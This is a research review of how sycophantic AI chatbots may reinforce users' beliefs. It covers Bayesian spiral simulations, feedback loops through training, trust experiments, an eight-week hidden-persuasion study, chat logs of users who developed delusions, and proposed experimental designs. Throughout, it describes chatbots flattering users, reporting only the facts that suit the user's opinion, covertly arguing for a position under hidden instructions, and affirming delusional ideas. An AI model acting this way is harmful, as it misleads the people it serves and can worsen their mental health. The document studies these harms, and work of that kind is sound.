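Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts out undecided, at 50 percent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

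1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts, such as news headlines. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
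4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In the simplest version, the user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. She therefore thinks a claim that vaccines are dangerous is 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as likely if they are dangerous as if they are not, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5. One such claim raises her belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50 to 60 percent, and a second raises it to 69 percent. Once she has heard 12 more claims on the false side than on the true side, she is more than 99 percent sure. Each claim on the false side also makes her more likely to state that opinion again, and a sycophantic chatbot will then support it again.

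Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, π. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but were significantly more common even when π was 0.1. When π was 1, half of the users spiralled, because nothing in the chatbot's messages then depended on the truth. Many of the others became just as sure of the right answer. Two people who start undecided and use the same chatbot can therefore end up certain of opposite things, as the echo-chamber claim predicts.

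Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts it can choose from supports that claim 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40 percent for a fact picked at random.

The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. She begins by treating every rate of sycophancy (π) as equally likely and learns about the chatbot and the vaccines together, so a run of agreeable answers makes her more sceptical. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher rates, the agreement was so obvious that she learned to discount it. A sycophantic chatbot that reported only true facts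 misled this user more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users who expect agreement can allow for it. Their argument concerns average beliefs, whereas the simulations count extreme cases, so the two need not conflict. Extreme cases must be rare for a well-informed user. If she starts at even odds and understands how the chatbot works, her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining risk is sometimes small, but note that even 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

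The realistic value of π is unclear. The researchers suggest 50 to 70 percent, based on the SycEval test. However, *An Echo Chamber of One* reports that models in SycEval abandoned a correct answer to match a mistaken user only 14.66 percent of the time. The higher range presumably includes agreement with users who were right.

The simulated user is also more exposed to the chatbot's influence than most people are. It has no friends or newspapers to consult, and it treats the hundredth supportive message as new evidence. Chandra and colleagues think people could resist a sycophantic chatbot no better than this simulated user does, but someone who ignored most of the chatbot's messages, or checked them elsewhere, would do better.

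### When models learn from their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower feedback loop that runs through training. Developers train new models partly on what users write and prefer, and earlier models may already have influenced those users. The researchers suggest that shared beliefs could circulate through this loop until alternatives almost disappear, an outcome they call lock-in.

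In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and also learns from the AI's estimate, which itself draws on the users' estimates. Users who treat the AI as an independent source therefore count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's estimate and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means that they trust it as much as their own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

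(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and otherwise converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

This would create one echo chamber for everybody instead of one for each person. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising models would only replace it with many small ones. By their formula, though, lock-in is harder to reach in a small chamber. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so the product of the two weights has to exceed 1. Even if the assistant gave the user's opinion full weight, the user would have to trust the assistant more than their own judgement.

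The researchers also simulated the loop with language models. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy, presented to the group as an expert, summarised the group's opinions and sent the summary back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions to consult the expert and update their beliefs, and they received no new evidence from elsewhere.

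Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with OpenAI's models through a third-party website. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in what people wrote narrowed over time among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and do not know what caused the drops. They also measured what people wrote about, which can narrow without people becoming more certain of their views.

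### Trust and reliance

For an individual user, the loop depends on whether agreement builds trust and brings people back. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week experiment that recruited 1,400 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group that completed only surveys. They asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They chose situations where the user might be acting unwisely, since uncritical agreement could do the most harm there. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

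The study's main outcomes were about relationships and reliance, not political beliefs. People in every group still preferred advice from close friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

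Participants felt more understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Their certainty about their own perspective did not build up over time. It was no higher with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one, though it was higher than with the challenging one. The experiment therefore supports the idea that agreement strengthens people's attachment to an assistant, but not the idea that it makes them more certain with each conversation. The evidence on certainty is weaker than it may seem, because participants picked a topic for each conversation, so the ratings do not follow one belief over time.

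In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best. The researchers had used a second model call to strip validating language from the neutral version, so this doesn't mean people wanted more agreement than ordinary products offer.

Trust may grow with repeated use even when nobody makes the chatbot more agreeable. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. As the days passed, they rated it as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to follow its advice, whether or not it had personal information about them. They also revealed more about themselves with each session, and the increase was steeper when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. An assistant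 that mirrors its users would therefore have more to mirror over time. The analysis excluded the roughly 10 percent of people who dropped out, some of whom may have liked the chatbot less.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an assistant could change political opinions during ordinary use. They built an assistant that looked much like ChatGPT and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and, after giving the voters four weeks to get used to the assistant, randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

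For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every person. It was to bring up UBI only when relevant, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. One of these groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation during the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money.

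Even so, the assistant seldom had a chance to mention UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned UBI, but only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations mentioned it.

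The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for, with a 95 percent confidence interval from very close to zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion's effect corresponds to a shift of about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation's to about 21 points.

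The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect. For people the assistant did reach, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. In a typical conversation with hidden persuasion, the sentences that named UBI totalled only 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

The effect did not visibly build up. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment, and the estimates showed no upward trend. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. In a later analysis, the effect was 0.099 among people with an opening within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those with one within a week. Each nudge may have faded quickly,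 but the comparison can't establish this because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in. The study is also a weak test of the effect of frequent repetition, since there were only about two mentions of UBI per person in eight weeks.

An earlier experiment on the same platform suggests that a focused conversation can have a more lasting effect. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented a positive view to some and a balanced view to others. The positive version made attitudes 0.168 standard deviations more favourable, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The team had planned a similar follow-up for UBI but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

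### What the dose means for reinforcement

An assistant that mirrors its users may also rarely get the chance to influence their politics. On Velez's platform, abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Experiments that assign a political conversation therefore probably overstate how much an assistant affects most people's politics in an ordinary week.

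But the study doesn't settle whether assistants reinforce beliefs, because its assistant argued against the user. It also had to introduce a subject the user had not raised. An assistant that mirrors its users only has to respond to opinions they volunteer, and people with strong opinions may volunteer them often. Its whole answer can be about the subject, instead of a sentence or two.

People may also be more wary of opposition than of agreement. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased, so agreement may meet less resistance. But someone who already supports a policy has less room to increase their support, so reinforcement might shift opinions even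 less than opposition does.

Another problem is that all three groups in the study used an assistant for eight weeks. If ordinary use had made people surer of what they already thought about UBI, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not have shown it. A more direct test would need a group without an assistant. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* outlines a six-month experiment of this kind, but it is only a proposal.

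### Delusional spirals

Some people have developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 such users, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half of the logs contained grand scientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One of the users died by suicide.

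A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human annotators 77.9 percent of the time in a test sample. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of the users' messages and at least one sign of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages. However, the signs of sycophancy also included summarising what the user had said, which is often a normal part of a helpful answer. Such summaries appeared in 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't show how unusual these rates are.

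Agreement in the logs does not prove that the chatbots made the delusions worse. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of influence in largely the same logs. They found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. The users' influence on the chatbots was stronger at first, with a coefficient of 5.68 compared with 1.25 in the other direction, but it faded faster.

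The user and the chatbot influenced each other only briefly. The chatbot's influence on the user halved in less than one of the user's turns. Each party's influence on its own later messages lasted longer, halving in about two and a half turns. When Mehta and colleagues added up the effects over time, they found that the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest. If that is right, starting a new conversation might interrupt a spiral, unless the product's memory brings the old material back.

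Prediction still does not prove cause, because a worsening illness or a change of subject could produce delusional messages from both sides. The labelling method may also have exaggerated the connection, because the language model saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each one. An experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions would be unethical, so researchers have tested the chatbots instead. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 affected users to test newer chatbots and found that they still behaved in ways typical of these spirals. This result shows that the risk remains, but not how a user would have responded to the new answers.

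The logs also can't show how common such cases are. Moore and colleagues advertised for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and received other logs through journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Every case they kept involved an agreeable chatbot, but hundreds of millions of people use similar chatbots, and the study has no data on how many of those people were unharmed. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. This count doesn't give a rate either, because many affected people may never contact the group.

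OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people in 2025, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. As *An Echo Chamber of One* points out, the estimate does not separate delusions associated with AI from other psychosis. Some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues found a low rate of severe potential for false beliefs in conversations with Claude, but they counted conversations, not people. Privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, so they could not see whether one person's beliefs grew stronger from one conversation to the next. Among conversations users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of people may have begun to leave ratings.

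## How to measure belief reinforcement in assistants

Two experiments come close to measuring belief reinforcement over weeks of use. Ibrahim and colleagues gave people more and less agreeable assistants for three weeks but did not track any one belief. Velez and colleagues tracked one belief for eight weeks, but their assistant argued against it. A study could combine the two designs and use methods from research on feeds.

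### Separating wording from stored context

Suppose a supporter and an opponent of rent control each ask their own assistant about it. On a scale from 0 (against rent control) to 10 (for it), the supporter's answer scores 7.5 and the opponent's scores 4. The 3.5-point gap could come from differences in how the two people worded their questions or in what their assistants had stored about them.

To separate these causes, researchers could send each person's exact question again from a blank account, with no memories, custom instructions or earlier conversations. Let s(w, m) be the score of the answer to wording w with stored context m, and let 0 stand for a blank account. Then

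total gap = s(w₁, m₁) − s(w₂, m₂)

wording part = s(w₁, 0) − s(w₂, 0)

context part = total gap − wording part

If the blank account's answers score 6.5 and 5, wording accounts for 1.5 points of the gap and stored context for the other 2.

This method keeps the question the same and changes the stored history. It is based on the counterfactual bots that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used on YouTube. Two studies have tried parts of it on assistants. Jain and colleagues put fixed questions to models with and without students' real conversations, and Wang and colleagues had people paste identical prompts into their own accounts. Because everyone's question was the same, neither study could measure how much people's own wording contributes.

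Morosini and colleagues explain that most audits can't separate the effect of users' behaviour from the platform's response to signals, such as age, because they compare users who differ in both. They define the response to a signal as the difference in expected outcomes when the same behaviour is paired with different signals. With an assistant, the wording of a question is the behaviour and the stored context is the signal. Researchers could therefore also send the supporter's question with the opponent's stored context, and vice versa. A leading question might get agreement whatever the assistant has stored, while a neutral one might let the stored context affect the answer more. If so, the measured effects of wording and context would depend on which combination the researchers started from, so they should publish the scores for all four.

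A fair comparison also needs the same app and model version. It needs several answers to each question, because answers vary by chance. Jain and colleagues generated three per context. They also tested unrelated conversations as long as each student's, to check whether any long history would have had the same effect.

Only the first message of a conversation can be replayed cleanly, because later messages respond to the assistant's earlier replies. Such short replays can also mislead. When Velez and colleagues tested their hidden instructions on 100 opening messages, the assistant raised universal basic income (UBI) in 30 percent of conversations when told to support it and 23 percent when told to oppose it. The gap was wider in live use, where UBI came up in the first week for 29 percent of people whose assistant was told to support it and 16 percent of those whose assistant was told to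 oppose it.

The assistant also contributes to the wording part. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that in 18.3 percent of exchanges, users followed a direction proposed by the model. Some questions were therefore partly the assistant's idea, and people may also pick up its phrases.

### A regression for reinforcement

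The split describes answers, so measuring beliefs takes a randomised experiment. Researchers could ask people their position on a scale from −3 (strongly against) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (strongly in favour), assign them to a more or less agreeable assistant, and ask again some weeks later. They would then fit

post = a + b × prior + c × T + d × (T × prior)

Here prior and post are the person's positions before and after, and T is 1 for the more agreeable assistant and 0 for the other. The numbers a and b describe what happens with the less agreeable assistant. The effect of the more agreeable assistant is c + d × prior, where c is a shift in the same direction for everyone, like the rightward shift that X's algorithm caused, and d measures reinforcement. If d is positive, the more agreeable assistant pushes supporters up and opponents down.

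For example, suppose a = 0, b = 0.8, c = 0.05 and d = 0.1.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Position before | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| After the less agreeable assistant | +1.60 | −1.60 |
| After the more agreeable assistant | +1.85 | −1.75 |
| Effect of the extra agreement | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The average effect across these two people is only 0.05, so a plain average can hide reinforcement. Both people also end up closer to neutral than they began, even with the more agreeable assistant. This often happens in surveys because some extreme answers are partly due to chance, and the same people answer more moderately next time. A before-and-after comparison alone would therefore suggest that the agreeable assistant had moderated their views. Comparing the two assistants avoids this mistake, since chance affects both groups equally.

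Velez and colleagues' results can be put in this form by coding supporters of UBI as +1 and opponents as −1. Supporters moved 0.022 standard deviations against UBI and opponents moved 0.057 towards it, which gives c ≈ 0.018 and d ≈ −0.040. We would expect a negative d because the assistant argued against everybody. The positive c may be due to chance, or to the assistant raising UBI more often when it was arguing in favour. Running the same experiment with the instruction reversed, so that the assistant supported each person's view, would directly test whether agreement can reinforce beliefs in everyday use.

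The regression assumes that someone twice as far from neutral moves twice as much. This could easily be wrong, since several of the effects in feed experiments were among moderates. Velez and colleagues found no sign that their hidden persuasion worked differently on people with stronger opinions. Researchers should therefore also estimate the effect separately for people with weak and strong views.

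### Ceiling effects and measurement error

Someone who starts at +3 has no stronger answer to choose. Suppose equal numbers of people start at −3, −1, +1 and +3, and the agreeable assistant moves each of them 0.3 points further from zero. The regression should give d = 0.12. But the scale can't record the change for people at either end, so the estimate falls to 0.03.

Ceilings can also make a political lean look like moderation. If an assistant moved everyone 0.3 points to the right, people already at the right-hand end would appear not to move. The estimate of d would then be −0.045, as if the assistant had drawn people together. It helps to use a finer scale and to ask several questions of different strength, such as one about limiting rent increases and another about freezing rents completely.

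Random error in the first survey also shrinks the estimate of d. If 80 percent of the variation in people's first answers reflects real differences of opinion and the rest is noise, a true d of 0.10 will appear as about 0.08. When most participants start on the same side, some of the missing reinforcement appears in c instead. To correct for this, researchers can measure each belief several times before the experiment and average the answers. Velez and colleagues had six measurements of each person's view of UBI before treatment began.

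Researchers need to ask about certainty separately, because a person can become surer of a position without changing it. A simple score would be the person's certainty from 0 to 100, positive for supporters and negative for opponents. Someone who goes from 70 percent certain in favour to 70 percent certain against would move from +70 to −70 instead of appearing unchanged. This score works with the same regression, and it would also avoid the ambiguity in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people became more confident in their decisions but not in the side they had first favoured.

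### Choosing what to vary

Researchers could make one assistant more agreeable than another in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| What differs between groups | What the comparison measures | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on or off | The effect of stored personal details | *Tailored to you*, on relationship advice |
| System prompt | The effect of a chosen amount of agreement | Ibrahim and colleagues, on personal advice |
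| Penalty on agreement during training | The effect of agreement that training adds | Tests on models, without users |
| Weight on user approval during training | The effect of training on approval | Tests on models, with simulated users |

Turning memory off is easy, but it also makes an assistant less useful, so the groups with and without memory would differ in more than how much the assistant agrees with users. It also wouldn't undo approval training, and an assistant trained to please can still agree with whatever the user writes in the current conversation.

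Changing the system prompt gives researchers the most control, and they can do it without a developer's help. This method can establish how a given level of agreement affects people. But because the researchers choose that level themselves, the results can't show whether approval training makes real products that agreeable.

Only the last treatment in the table isolates approval optimisation. In simplified form, a developer trains a model on

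reward = r_other + w × r_approval

where r_approval scores how much users are likely to approve of an answer, r_other covers accuracy, safety and the rest, and w is the weight on approval. The developer would train two copies of the same base model, one with the usual w and one with w = 0, and keep the data, system prompt and memory the same. If people randomly assigned to the first copy ended up with more extreme or more certain versions of their original beliefs, training on approval would be the cause.

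Approval training rewards more than agreement, since users may also like warm, confident or long answers. A third copy could be trained with the usual weight on approval plus a penalty on agreement. Comparing the first copy with the second would give the total effect of approval training, and comparing the first with the third would give the part due to agreement. If only the first comparison showed a difference, the cause would probably be something else that users like.

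On contested questions, where the developer has no accepted answer, the penalty could apply to how much a model's answer changes when the user's stated opinion is reversed. It would need exceptions for requests such as help with a speech.

Before recruiting participants, the developer should test the copies with scripted users. If the copy trained on approval is no more agreeable than the others, the training has not produced the agreeableness that is supposed to reinforce users' beliefs. Approval also shapes products when companies choose which models to release partly by how much users like them, and the experiment would not measure that effect.

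A comparison group without an assistant would show the effect of using one at all, but dropout rates can differ between the groups. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 15.7 percent of people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10 percent of those without. If people who dislike an agreeable assistant are the ones who leave, those who remain can't be fairly compared with the group without one.

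### How many people the study needs

Most people rarely discuss any given political topic with an assistant, so the average effect across all users will be small even if the effect on those who do is substantial. If 10 percent of users discuss the topic and each moves 0.2 standard deviations towards their own side, the average effect is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 standard deviations.

A study has 80 percent power if it would find a statistically significant result four times out of five when the effect is real. With the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level, this requires a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. For an effect of 0.02, that is about 0.007. Velez and colleagues had a standard error of 0.018 with 2,566 people. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so the number of people needed is

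N = 2,566 × (2.8 × 0.018 / 0.02)² ≈ 16,000

The answer is very sensitive to both guesses.

| Share who discuss the topic | Shift among them | Average effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 65,000 |
| 10% | 0.068 | 0.0068 | 140,000 |

The 0.2 is an assumption that lies between Velez and colleagues' estimate for people the hidden persuasion reached (0.068, used in the last row) and the effect of one open conversation (0.36). The calculation also assumes that people who never discuss the topic don't change their views, that the two groups are about the same size, and that the survey is as precise as Velez and colleagues', which took repeated measurements beforehand. A one-sided test, which Velez and colleagues used for their main result, would reduce the 16,000 to about 13,000. Comparing three versions of an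 assistant would raise the 16,000 to about 24,000.

These figures include only people who complete the final survey. In Velez's study 81 percent did, so a two-group study would have to assign about 20,000 people. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to get 3,160 participants. At that rate, the two-group study would need about 32 million invitations, but the three states they recruited from have only 13.1 million voters with an email address on file.

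Existing studies of personalised assistants are far too small to detect the effect considered here. *Tailored to you* aimed for 380 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 with at least 90 percent power. That effect size was a reasonable target for outcomes such as feeling close to a chatbot after five daily conversations, but it is 15 times the one considered here.

The experiment would need fewer participants if it included only people who already discuss the topic. Researchers could monitor conversations for a month before assigning people to groups, then keep those who raised it. If half of them went on to discuss it during the experiment, the average effect would be 0.1, and about 650 people would be enough. The selection has to use conversations from before the assignment, because an agreeable assistant might encourage people to talk more about politics. The result would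 apply only to people who discuss the topic, but reinforcement is most plausible for them.

### Getting real conversations

The wording-context split needs real questions and real stored context. Researchers can get both from users, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. Participants requested their data and donated it through a website the researchers had built. They received $5, plus small payments for a survey and optional files. The donated data contained about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026.

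Donated histories have an advantage over WildChat, a public collection from a free chatbot service whose users knew their conversations would be shared. Even among WildChat's heaviest users, conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6 in the donated data. Participants could also donate their ratings of ChatGPT's answers. With enough ratings, outside researchers could test whether people give more thumbs-up ratings to answers that agree with them, which otherwise requires companies' private data.

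Donated chat logs can't establish how an assistant affected anyone's beliefs, because they come without random assignment or a survey of users' opinions at the time. They may not allow researchers to replay the conversations exactly either. Dash and colleagues recovered saved memories from donated ChatGPT logs, but the files that Karnam and colleagues describe don't include the complete input behind each answer, and the company may have retired the model that produced it. Researchers would do better to recruit participants first and replay each question soon after the participant asks it. Wang and colleagues have called on companies to share anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalisation works.

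Developers are in the best position to run the experiment. They can change the approval weight, they have enough users, and they already test new models on some of their users, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. A company could add questions about beliefs to such a test. The Meta election studies suggest that, for the result to be trusted, outside researchers should fix the analysis in advance and the company should disclose every change it makes to the product during the experiment.

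### What European law now covers

The EU's Digital Services Act may give researchers another way to measure belief reinforcement. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Hartmann and colleagues recommended using the Act to study echo chambers, partly because much of the existing research comes from the United States.

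On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal, well above the threshold of 45 million. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service under these rules and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore can't yet rely on the new duties.

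It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties will apply to its search function, and that many questions will be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise it. To study reinforcement, researchers would also need conversations in which ChatGPT didn't use search, such as those about a quarrel, and the memories it drew on for its answers. If they get access only to search, they could study which sources ChatGPT cites to different users but not most of what it tells them.

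Even broad access to data would not let researchers assign people to different models. They could ask for the results of experiments OpenAI has already run, if the rules turn out to cover them, but those experiments may not have measured beliefs.

### Privacy

Stored context is hard to share safely. Dash and colleagues found that 28 percent of the ChatGPT memories they examined contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, and 54 percent of participants had at least one memory in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. Those categories also include political opinions, which researchers studying political reinforcement would be looking for. Conversations also mention friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

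Researchers have found ways to partly protect participants' privacy. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file containing names and contact details, kept the rest of the data on secure servers and promised to delete it within three years of finishing the study. Jain and colleagues let participants remove any exchange from the study, and only six people did, removing 14 queries in total. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed ChatGPT memories for health information with a Llama model, which researchers can run on their own computers instead of sending private text to another company.

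Replaying questions creates an extra risk because it sends someone's history to a model again. Wang and colleagues had participants do this in their own accounts, which keeps the history where it already is. But the assistant might save something from the replayed question and use it in later answers, so participants would need a way to ask the question without updating the assistant's memory.

### Assigning people a sycophantic assistant

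An experiment on belief reinforcement may make some people more certain of false beliefs, and the effects can outlast the experiment. Velez and colleagues' assistant made some people's attitudes to social media more favourable. About eight weeks later, these people were still slightly less likely than a comparison group to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, although the effect on overall attitudes had nearly disappeared by the final survey.

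The safest design would give one group an ordinary assistant (T = 1) and the other a less agreeable one, so that nobody's assistant is more agreeable than the products people already use. Nyhan and colleagues made a similar choice on Facebook. As in their study, a null result would be hard to interpret, because a few weeks may not undo the effects of years of ordinary use.

If researchers do increase sycophancy, their choice of topic affects the risk to participants. Ibrahim and colleagues focused on possibly unwise decisions, which made their test informative but also increased the risk. A study of opinions on rent control or a four-day week would carry less risk than one about medical decisions or suspicions of a spouse. Researchers should also exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, because some heavy users have experienced delusional spirals.

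Informed consent is difficult because people who know their assistant is flattering them may discount what it tells them. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, without identifying the topic. A sycophancy study could similarly disclose that versions of the assistant differ in how readily they agree, and tell people afterwards which one they had. *Tailored to you* explained the study's purpose and each person's group to everyone at the end, including those who had dropped out, and offered to delete their data. In a study of beliefs, the explanation should also include the evidence the assistant left out.

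In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the same researchers noticed the model unexpectedly escalating the emotional content of some conversations, and they changed its instructions before the main study. Velez and colleagues used software that alerted them immediately to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. Such alerts protect participants, but they also mean researchers may read private conversations as they happen, so people should know this before they agree to take part.
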